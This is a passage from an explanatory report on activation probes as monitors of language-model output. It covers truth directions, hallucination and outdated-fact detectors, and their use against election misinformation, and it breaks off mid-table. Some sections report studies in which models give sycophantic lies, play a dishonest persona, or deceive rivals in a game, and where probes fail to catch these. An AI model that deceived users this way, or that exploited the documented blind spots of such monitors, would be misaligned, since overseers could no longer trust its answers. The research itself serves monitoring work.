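The same limit also applies to a person or a text classifier of any size reading the same X. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) quotes a content moderation worker interviewed for the study who found it hard to make correct decisions even with a solid policy, because there was "so much missing context" that moderators might not have access to.

The ceiling also assumes a detector with unlimited computing power and unlimited knowledge of how X relates to Y, and real detectors have neither. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It holds as much information in Shannon's sense as the plain text, since unlimited computation could recover one from the other, but a realistic reader can use the information far more easily after decryption. A language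 model's layers may do something similar for a probe by turning a long conversation into numbers from which a simple formula can pick out, say, a threat. Limited training data also matter. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), a response to Pimentel and colleagues, shows that the data processing inequality need not hold for what a probe can learn from a finite set of examples.

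The results for high-stakes conversations are consistent with this. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes on 8- and 27-billion-parameter models outperformed every text classifier they built from a 1-billion-parameter model. The advantage mostly disappeared when the model reading the text was as large as the monitored model. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe scored 0.916, and the model itself scored 0.929 when prompted to judge the text. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe scored slightly higher than the prompted model, 0.887 against 0.877.

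Some of a probe's advantage could come from the monitored model's parametric knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's own activations reveal about whether it will answer a question correctly. It compared probes on those activations with probes on other models given the same question. Overall, the probes on other models mostly did as well. When the comparison was limited to questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. So a comparable model given the same text can supply most of what such a probe finds, but a small remainder seems to depend on what the particular model has memorized.

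The proof also does not rule out using activations to answer questions about the model itself. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that activations carry information about the weights, which a monitor that reads only the text does not have. In one experiment, a simple probe could detect from the activations whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the conversation alone does not settle. This is a good reason to use activation monitors to detect hidden dispositions in a model, but it does not help with questions about a licence, which is not a fact about the model.

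Monitors can also fall far short of the ceiling. Denamganaï had a language model act as a judge and pick the true description of a conversation from among false ones that differed in a detail or two. On a scale where 0% is the score with mismatched evidence and 100% is perfect, the judge scored between 92% and 100% when it read the conversation. When it instead read an automatic English translation of a single activation, it scored 12% for one monitored model and about 25% for the other. Much of that loss probably occurs in the translation, which a probe doesn't need, but the result shows that information can be present in activations and still be hard to extract.

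### Where the limit matters most

For threats and other violations that can be identified from the text alone, Y depends only on X, and the lowest possible error is zero. The same is true of claims about well-established facts. The claim that lead in drinking water is harmless is false in every conversation, so a detector with unlimited knowledge would always classify it correctly. Whether a real monitor catches the claim depends on whether the model learned the fact and whether the probe can find it, and no information-theoretic limit prevents either.

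The voter registration deadline is a less clear case. The new deadline is also the same in every conversation, so an ideal detector would take it into account. But nobody can train that detector on data collected before the deadline moved, so for a monitor built from such data, it makes more sense to treat the deadline as uncertain. If one deadline in twenty has moved since training, and nothing in the questions is related to which ones moved, the best detector passes every answer that gives the old date. Its error rate is only 5%, but it catches none of the wrong dates, so a low error rate can be as misleading as a high AUROC.

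Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* about facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous. They consider a classifier that must separate valid statements from errors, given equal numbers of each. On facts it has no way to learn, its error rate can be close to one half, the same as tossing a coin. The difficulty extends to facts that the training data barely mention. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, they expect a model fresh from its initial training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Some local election rules may be similarly hard to learn, even when they haven't changed for years.

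The limit is most severe when a violation depends on a context of use that nobody has stated. If an assistant sends a diagnosis to an e-mail address that could belong to a doctor or an employer, somebody could at least look up whose address it is. Sometimes the deciding fact doesn't exist yet. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) gives the example of a generated image of a protest, which may be harmless with an accurate description but becomes harmful with a made-up caption that attributes it to a different event. A monitor that runs while the model generates the image can't take account of a caption that the user hasn't written.

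## Do activations encode whether a statement is true?

An activation monitor can catch a well-known falsehood, such as the claim that lead in drinking water is harmless, only if true and false statements produce consistently different activations.

Azaria and Mitchell tested whether activations encode truth in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They collected about 6,000 simple statements on six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", roughly half of them false. They ran the statements through a language model and trained a small neural network to predict from the model's activations whether each statement was true. To check that the network had learned more than facts about particular subjects, they trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, with fairly good results.

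Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a larger model and also got good results, except on negated statements. Probes that had classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly did worse than chance on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", getting only 37% to 41% right. Adding the affirmative versions of the same facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies, raised the accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in general.

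### From pairs of sentences to a direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used a simpler probe and more uniform sentences. For each city on a list, they wrote one true statement, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", and one that named the wrong country. They chose which wrong country to name so that a statement ending in "China", for example, was no more likely to be true than any other.

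Next, they looked for where the model stores its assessment of the whole statement. They asked Llama 2 models whether a statement about Chicago was true. The statement was false of Chicago but true of Toronto, and they replaced some of the activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto. In the smaller models, replacing the activations at the end of the statement, including the full stop, strongly affected the answer. They therefore took their activations from the full stop.

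The calculation itself is short. Let μ⁺ be the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. The truth direction is the difference:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. Then θ = (2, −1), and the midpoint between the averages is (2, 1.5). If a new statement has the activation (2.5, 1), that activation differs from the midpoint by (0.5, −0.5). Its score is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1.5, which is above zero, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

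Directions found using statements about one subject often separated true from false statements about another. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

True statements tend to be more probable as text, so a truth direction might only measure probability. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to tell likely from unlikely endings in text that makes no factual claims. The probe separated true from false statements well on datasets where the true statements are also the more probable ones, but it did worse than chance on some others, especially negated statements. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. The truth directions therefore measure something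 besides probability.

They also added the direction to the model's activations while it processed a false statement about a Spanish word. One direction, computed from city statements and their negations, moved the 13-billion-parameter model 85% of the way to labelling false statements true as confidently as it labelled true ones. But a direction computed from likely and unlikely text moved it 70% of the way, which weakens the evidence that the first direction represents truth. The second direction may have worked so well because truth and probability almost coincide in the Spanish statements.

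In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how much of this the wording alone could explain, using classifiers that saw only combinations of letters and words. They reached 97% to 99% accuracy on the number comparisons, so a probe's high score within those datasets is weak evidence that it detects truth. But when Garg trained such a classifier on numbers and tested it on Spanish words, it got 49%, compared with 97% for the published probes. This is good evidence that the probes use something the model computes. Transfer from statements about cities to their negations remained poor, at 75% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 37% for the 70-billion-parameter one.

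### Why "not" can reverse the scores

Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe may learn "close association" instead of truth. Paris and France are closely associated, which goes with truth in "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in "Paris is not in France". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe activations with two directions:

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average for the dataset, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, has the same effect in affirmative and negated statements, while the effect of the polarity direction, t_P, changes sign when the statement is negated.

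This explains how a probe can do worse than chance. With affirmative statements only, the difference between the averages for true and false is proportional to t_G + t_P. A true negated statement lies at t_G − t_P from its own average, so the probe gives it a score proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is the longer of the two, this is negative, and the probe ranks true negated statements below false ones. If they are equally long, the probe does no better than chance. Training on affirmative and negated statements together cancels t_P. A classifier built on this description distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

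The balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on city statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. By layer 12, where Bürger and his co-authors had done their analysis, each accounted for about a third. In the middle layers, the general direction became dominant and the probes worked on negated statements too.

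So a developer who chose layer 5 because it scored very well on affirmative statements would get a monitor that passes false negated statements and flags true ones. The middle layers seem safer. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also found that truth probes were most accurate there, in every model and dataset tested.

### Five kinds of truth

By 2026, some researchers had found truth directions that carried over between subjects, and others had found directions that seemed almost unrelated. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both findings can be right. They propose that a model has directions of varying generality, some that work for every kind of statement, some for a few kinds and some for only one. To test this, they put together five kinds of statements:

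| Kind of truth | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

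Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first four kinds, about 1,200 statements each, and Ying and colleagues removed ambiguous ones. The ethical judgements came from an existing dataset. For all but the ethical judgements, the user's message was "Please tell me a fact" and the statement was the model's reply. The researchers averaged the activations over the reply's tokens at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B.

Probes trained and tested on the same kind of statement had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on one kind also worked well on the others. For instance, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

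The same probes did little better than guessing on two sets of lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One set consisted of sycophantic answers. The researchers asked the model a multiple-choice science question, then asked it again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured one answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the expert's, and compared these lies with replies given when the expert favoured the model's original answer.

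For the other set, called expectation-inverted, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. False statements then did what the user asked, so the researchers counted the true ones as lies. A probe that responded only to literal truth would rank the statements backwards, with an AUROC near 0, while one that responded only to whether the model was meeting the user's expectations would score near 1. The result, near 0.55, fits neither pattern. This matters for misinformation, which depends on whether a statement is literally true, because a one-line instruction apparently made the probe's signal less clear.

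A probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best probe for that domain. They conclude that general truth directions exist, even though training on a single domain often fails to find them.

They also found a way to predict when a probe will transfer. The usual measure of similarity between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which treats every dimension alike. In their data, fewer than 100 dimensions out of 8,192 contained most of the variation, so the rest mainly added noise. They weighted the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

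cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Two probes can therefore look unrelated by cosine similarity and still give similar scores.

Training a base model to be a chat assistant also changes these directions. Probes for the other kinds of truth detected sycophantic answers somewhat better in base models than in chat models. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

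Ying and colleagues looked for more specialized directions by first removing the general ones from the activations. Probes trained on what remained could still identify true statements in their own domain but did little better than chance elsewhere. The researchers then tested whether the directions affect a model's answers by adding them to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed 1,024 factual questions. The average effects were small: the specialized directions raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5%, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. One possible reason for the decrease is that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, since the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the odds even more. The general direction may still be useful in a monitor, which only has to detect falsehoods, but there is little evidence that the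 model uses it to answer questions.

### Harder statements and other prompts

Most of the statements in these experiments are very simple. Poulis and colleagues made theirs gradually harder. They started with single facts about a city, then used negated facts, two facts joined by "and", and finally claims about how many cities on a list are in a given country. They did the same with arithmetic, using one, two or three operations.

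Probes trained on single facts still worked for two facts joined by "and". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), by other researchers, had found the same, with somewhat weaker results for "or". Counting was much harder. A probe trained and tested on lists of five cities had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two scored only 0.57 on lists of five. Performance began to break down at three cities. In arithmetic, probes trained on problems with two operations scored below 0.65 on problems with three.

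The models had presumably learned where these cities are, so missing facts probably aren't the problem. But Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models, which had at most 9 billion parameters, could answer the questions. If a model can't count the cities, its activations may not contain a count for a probe to find. Checking election misinformation often requires a similar step. For example, to check whether someone who moves house three weeks before an election can still register, a model has to combine a deadline with a count of days.

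The prompt also matters. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the truth directions for the two formats were almost at right angles. Ordinary cosine similarity, which they used for this comparison, can be misleading, but the probes' performance also fell sharply at some layers when the prompt changed. Other models seem less sensitive. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), probes trained on plain text had AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.99 on statements in a chat format. A developer would be wise to train a monitor on text in the same format as the text it will monitor.

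### Familiar facts in unfamiliar wording

A statement can also be unusual without being harder to verify. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered the wording of test statements without changing the facts. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, rearranged clauses to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They also tested negation, which reverses a statement's truth value. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a low probability to a text's words.

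Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version, so a low score can't be due to a probe having been trained only on clean text. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, probes for Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. In all four datasets they tested, the score fell as perplexity rose. How quickly it fell varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest, was the least robust, while the score for the small Gemma-3 4B hardly fell.

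Translation lowered the scores without measurably raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity, as measured by perplexity, can't be the only cause. Negation did not lower the scores of one type of probe once the researchers had trained it on negated statements. This suggests that Levinstein and Herrmann's result came from how they trained their probes, and that the activations did contain information about truth.

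The decline was about as steep for questions the model had answered correctly in an ordinary test. Haller and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's knowledge is itself fragile. But a model that answers a question correctly in its usual form may still fail on a garbled version. When the researchers asked the model directly whether the altered statements were true, its own judgements also became less reliable.

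Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of these alterations are artificial, but people do post rumours with spelling mistakes, and many voters ask questions in Spanish. A misinformation monitor tested only on correctly spelled English sentences could do much worse on such messages.

### A truth signal or a plausibility signal?

These results can be interpreted in two ways. The more hopeful interpretation is that models have a general truth signal, which probes fail to learn when their training data contain an easier cue. The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish words supports this, as do the recovery on negated statements and Ying and colleagues' jointly trained probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an extreme example from a game in which a model deceives rivals but not allies. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on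 conversations with rivals, and one trained on both had an AUROC of 1.000. However, the prompt stated the true value, so the probe may have detected a copy of it.

Joint training could succeed even if the probe finds nothing the domains share, because a probe has thousands of weights and could combine a separate cue for each domain. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why the general direction doesn't improve the model's answers. They also warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new types of deception.

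A more sceptical reading is that probes respond to plausibility, or to resemblance to the model's training text. Haller and colleagues' results and the reversed scores in early layers fit this reading best. But Haller and colleagues' results by subject are harder to explain this way. Scores for statements about history fell sharply even though those statements had low perplexity, while scores for electrical engineering, which was less familiar, fell less.

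Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a high score can't show whether a probe has found "true", "true and commonly believed" or "true and easily verified online". A probe learns to predict labels, and researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, so the three properties coincide in the dataset. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that this problem applies to their own data.

A method that needs no labels doesn't avoid this problem. Burns and colleagues had proposed training a probe so that the probabilities it gives to a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that many other properties pass this test:

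P(true and commonly believed) + P(false or not commonly believed) = 1

The method was between 50% and 57% accurate on simple statements, and the probes had usually learned only whether a sentence contained a negation.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation of how a truth signal could arise. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so a model that distinguishes the two kinds of text can predict the next words better. In the paper's small artificial model, a direction separating true from false emerged after the model had memorized individual facts. This process would produce a fairly general signal, but arguably one for whether a statement is the sort of thing reliable texts assert, which isn't quite the same as whether it is true.

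The evidence seems to rule out the simplest sceptical explanation, that probes detect only wording or the probability of the text. It doesn't rule out that they detect common belief or agreement with reliable texts, because reliable texts agree about almost every statement tested.

### Tests made of settled facts

The researchers chose such statements deliberately. Ying and colleagues asked Gemini for "basic, widely-known facts" that were "simple and uncontroversial". Marks and Tegmark included only cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, and when they adapted a dataset of more varied claims, they left out those on which human labellers had disagreed. This makes sense for studying how a model represents truth, since a wrong answer might otherwise only mean that the model never learned the fact. Some of Haller and colleagues' datasets are harder, including one about common misconceptions,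 but their questions also have known answers.

A provider therefore can't infer from an AUROC of 0.95 on such data how well a monitor would handle the claims that moderators argue about. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of whether a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment. Nobody can confidently label such claims true or false, so nobody can calculate an AUROC for them. A probe will still score them, but the scores may reflect little more than which side's arguments are more common in the training data.

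Obscure claims, such as those about local election rules, often have a correct label, but the model may have little stored knowledge about them for a probe to use.

The outdated registration deadline matches both what the model has stored and the text it was trained on, so a truth probe would probably classify it as true whichever of the two it detects. The new date might well get the lower score, and the monitor would then flag a correct answer.

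## Can a monitor catch a falsehood the model itself takes for true?

In most tests of truth directions, researchers write the false statements and the model only reads them. But a chatbot that gives the old registration deadline produces the falsehood itself. Researchers call a plausible but false answer a hallucination, and several groups have trained probes to detect these while the model writes. How well the probes work depends on why the answer is wrong. A model's activations may reflect that it has stored almost nothing about the subject, but there may be nothing unusual to detect if it has learned something false or outdated.

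### Two kinds of wrong answer

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, using two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The models completed 12,293 sentences about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. The researchers then sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person named in the sentence.

They illustrate the difference with two people. A model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston may still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". This is an unassociated hallucination, a false answer produced with little stored knowledge of the subject. Barack Obama's name, on the other hand, often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association helps a model answer some questions about him correctly, but it can also lead the model to write that he was born in Chicago, when he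 was born in Honolulu. This is an associated hallucination, a false answer produced by a strong learned association with the subject. (As an example of a correct answer, Cheang and colleagues say that Obama studied in Chicago. In fact he taught law there and studied elsewhere, so people make this kind of error too.)

To sort the errors, the researchers used the fact that a language model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones through a mechanism called attention. They blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

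JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ p·log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q·log₂(q/m)

Here p is a token's probability before blocking, q is its probability afterwards, m is the average of the two, and the sums run over all possible tokens. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of probabilities have no overlap. Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 90% and a single alternative 10%, and blocking the name changes these to 20% and 80%. The divergence is then about 0.40. If blocking only moves "Chicago" from 30% to 25%, the divergence is about 0.002.

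Cheang and colleagues classed an error as an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for correct answers. LLaMA-3-8B produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

### What the probes detected

They next trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers, and compared them with two simpler signals that don't use activations. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B:

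| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activation at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probes detected unassociated errors well, but Wikipedia page views predicted them nearly as well without using the model. Much of the probes' success may therefore come from detecting that a person is obscure.

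An AUROC of 0.69 for associated errors is better than guessing, so the activations contain some signal, but it would be hard to use. At one threshold, a detector caught 87% of unassociated errors and flagged under 8% of correct answers. At the same threshold, a detector for associated errors caught 60% and flagged 32% of correct answers.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, regardless of whether the result is true. Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because the researchers selected these errors for their strong dependence on the name. But the similarity also appeared when they altered the activations at the name or at the last token, interventions they had not used to sort the errors.

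Training a model to refuse gave a similar result. After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA-3-8B refused 82% of new questions of that kind, compared with only 33% when it was trained and tested on associated errors.

Associated errors are also more common for well-known people. Among the people with the fewest page views, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among those with the most, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so associated errors made up nearly 30% of the mistakes. A monitor tested mostly on obscure names could therefore do worse on false claims about a well-known politician.

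The experiment is limited to two small models and to questions with one-phrase answers about family members or birth dates. The questions don't cover birthplaces, so the Obama sentence is only an illustration. The dividing line between the two kinds of error is also somewhat arbitrary, and a lower one would probably move some of the harder cases into the associated group.

### Invented names in long answers

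Hallucination probes look considerably better in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which tested models with up to 70 billion parameters on answers several paragraphs long. The researchers looked for false "entities", such as invented names, dates and citations. An entity occupies specific tokens, so a probe can flag it as soon as the model writes it.

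The labels came from outside the model. Claude 4 Sonnet, another language model, picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and marked each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinated. A person independently checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 42. The researchers also inserted 904 known errors into passages based on Wikipedia. The labelling process caught 81% of them but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

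The simplest probe scores every token, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. In a phrase like "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so the researchers gradually put more weight on the highest-scoring token during training. They also trained a version with LoRA adapters, small additions to the model's weights that make detection more accurate but can slightly change what the model writes.

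On Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and the LoRA version 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, scored 0.71. The probes did equally well on medical questions they had not been trained on. At a false positive rate of 10%, the LoRA version caught 72% of hallucinated entities, while semantic entropy caught 39%.

Obeso and colleagues did not separate associated from unassociated errors, so their results don't contradict Cheang and colleagues'. Many of their errors may have been unassociated, because their prompts asked for as many specific details as possible, including citations and details of court cases, which encourages a model to go beyond what it has learned. They also labeled an entity as hallucinated if a web search found too little information about it, so the probe is partly trained to predict obscurity.

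Many errors, such as "Obama was born in Chicago", wrongly connect two real things, so there is no invented entity to flag. The labelling process sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, so the training data probably include some of these errors, but nobody knows how many the probes catch.

The probes seem to detect more than obscure names, since they also had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.88 on wrong solutions to math problems, which contain few names. However, semantic entropy did about as well as the simple probe on the smaller Llama model, so the probes may be detecting the model's uncertainty on these problems.

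More elaborate detectors haven't settled the question. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) used the same kind of labels and raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 with a small neural network. But at a false positive rate of 10%, the share of hallucinations caught rose only from 69% to 70%. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tracks how activations change from layer to layer and reports AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.84. Neither paper reports results separately for the two kinds of error.

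### When a model repeats its mistake

Two papers from 2026 test whether a model keeps giving the same wrong answer when asked the same question several times. This test differs from Cheang and colleagues' distinction but partly overlaps with it.

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each question three times. One answer dominated in 59% to 77% of the questions the models got wrong. Detectors that look for disagreement between answers miss such errors. They also tested models that write by filling in a whole text over several steps, using detectors that rely on signals from a single attempt. Repeated errors were again harder to detect, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.79. None of these detectors was an activation probe.

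In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) used activation probes on questions about company accounts. Among answers that a model gave eight times out of eight, the probes separated wrong from right with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.77, while the best signals based on the model's output reached only 0.55 to 0.63. But in a pilot, a probe on a copy of one model with random weights reached about 0.63, so the wording explains some of the probes' success. The probes also did worse when Wang trained them on one set of questions and tested them on another.

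Wang's questions included the relevant accounts, and the probes had their largest advantage on errors such as applying the wrong operation to the right numbers. Misreading or miscalculating may leave traces in a model's activations that recalling an outdated fact does not.

These models had at most 9 billion parameters, and Wang turned off the reasoning mode of the one that had it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested a more capable model, a Claude model, on questions that required choosing between two candidates, and separately asked it the two factual questions needed to decide. In 61% of its errors, it had answered both factual questions correctly. Complete ignorance of the facts accounted for at most 5.5% of the errors. A monitor that only detects missing knowledge could miss most errors like these.

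Even when a probe predicts errors well, it may only be detecting question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations from early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions of error across questions once the comparison accounted for difficulty, though they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added activations to a combination of several signals from the model's output, which raised the AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

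### Facts that changed after training

With the old registration deadline, unlike the Obama and Chicago example, the model correctly recalls what it learned. But a monitor might still detect that the question is about something that often changes.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, trained probes on six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to predict whether the answer to a question had changed since the model's training ended. They used dated records from Wikidata, a public database, to write 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organization or owned a company in a given year. The probes' AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.93 on facts kept out of their training.

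Probes for truth or uncertainty did little better than guessing at this task, with mean AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.56. These scores are weaker evidence against the probes than they seem, because the models also gave many wrong answers about facts that had not changed. Llama 2, for example, correctly answered only 279 of about 2,000 such questions, and even a perfect detector of wrong answers would have an AUROC of only about 0.57 on that mixture. The result still shows that a general error detector is a poor way to find outdated facts.

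The activations can't contain the name of a coach appointed after training ended. They can reflect how often a team changes its coach, though, and *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) had already found signs that models become uncertain fastest about facts that change often. Elbadry and colleagues therefore compared their probe with an estimate that uses only the history of each fact:

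s = 1 − exp(−ρ·(t − c))

Here ρ is the number of changes per year before the training cutoff, c is the date of the cutoff and t is the date in the question. For a team that changes its coach every two years, ρ is 0.5, so two years after the cutoff the score is 1 − e⁻¹, or 0.63. For a registration deadline that has moved once in twenty years, ρ is 0.05 and the score after the same two years is 0.10.

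This estimate had an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.91 for the probe on the same questions. The probe evidently uses something beyond the average rate of change, such as how long the current coach had already been in the job. But the researchers split their data by fact rather than by date, so the probe learned from other changes in the same period. They did not test whether a probe trained on past changes can predict later ones, and leave that to future work.

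An election deadline would probably be one of the harder cases. The probe's AUROC was 0.78 for facts that had never changed before the cutoff. It was also 0.78 for the quarter of facts with the fewest dated mentions in a large collection of web text, and 0.95 for the quarter with the most. None of the four main kinds of fact that Elbadry and colleagues used is a legal rule or a deadline. When they extended the data to 18 kinds and tested the probe on a kind missing from its training, the average AUROC was 0.82.

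The probe's label also applies to the fact in the question, regardless of the model's answer, so the probe could raise an alarm even if a chatbot finds the new deadline on a state website and reports it correctly.

### The wrong answers about voting

According to States United's *AI and Elections*, voting information goes out of date easily because registration deadlines, polling places and rules for postal ballots vary by state or locality and can change with each election.

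In the test of seven chatbots that McQue reported for NPR, 14% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The chatbots weren't answering from memory alone, so these errors may not be a good case for a monitor of outdated knowledge. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the study had collected 151,872 answers on voting and candidates, with about 1.57 million citations, or more than ten per answer.

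Bad sources can explain some errors. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a separate Washington Post test of more than 3,000 chatbot-written voter guides. The guides often contained errors because the chatbots had cited inaccurate websites, some of which also appeared to be AI-generated. If a web page in the conversation gives the old deadline and the model copies it accurately, a probe for missing knowledge is unlikely to respond.

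The differences between chatbots also suggest that missing facts are only part of the problem. Bot Mutiny's summary reports that Claude answered voting questions incorrectly one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten, and that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. The state deadlines were the same for all of them, so how each system finds and uses its sources probably matters a lot.

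### Deciding when to check

A hallucination probe seems most useful for choosing which answers to check. Elbadry and colleagues simulated this by looking up the 20% of questions with the highest scores. Choosing questions by the probe's scores caught 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% using the estimate based on past changes and 20% choosing at random. In Wang's financial test, reviewing 20% of one model's answers caught 45% of its errors.

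Blocking every flagged answer would have a much bigger drawback, because it would also block many correct answers. Obeso and colleagues had models stop and say "I don't know" when a probe's score passed a threshold. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

Based on the voting figures, about 139 of 1,000 answers on voting logistics would be wrong. A monitor as good as Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probe would flag roughly 100 of those, along with 86 correct answers. An automated system could reasonably look up all 186 on official election websites, whereas refusing to give them would deprive 86 voters of correct information.

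If the monitor instead performed as Cheang and colleagues' detector did on associated errors, it would flag about 84 wrong answers and 276 correct ones. It would miss another 55 wrong answers, which could easily include a correctly recalled deadline that has since moved. A provider therefore can't treat a low score as confirmation that a date is right, and looking up every answer would be safer for something as important as a registration deadline.

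## Does detecting lies help against misinformation?

Researchers who build lie detectors usually define a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false. Under this definition, a chatbot that gives an outdated registration deadline by mistake isn't lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) use this definition in *Did you lie?* and point out that it is broader than the everyday one, which normally also requires an intention to deceive.

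### Lies and errors

Suppose a state has moved its registration deadline from 9 October to 2 October, and a model has learned only the old date.

| | The model believes the statement | The model believes the statement is false |
|---|---|---|
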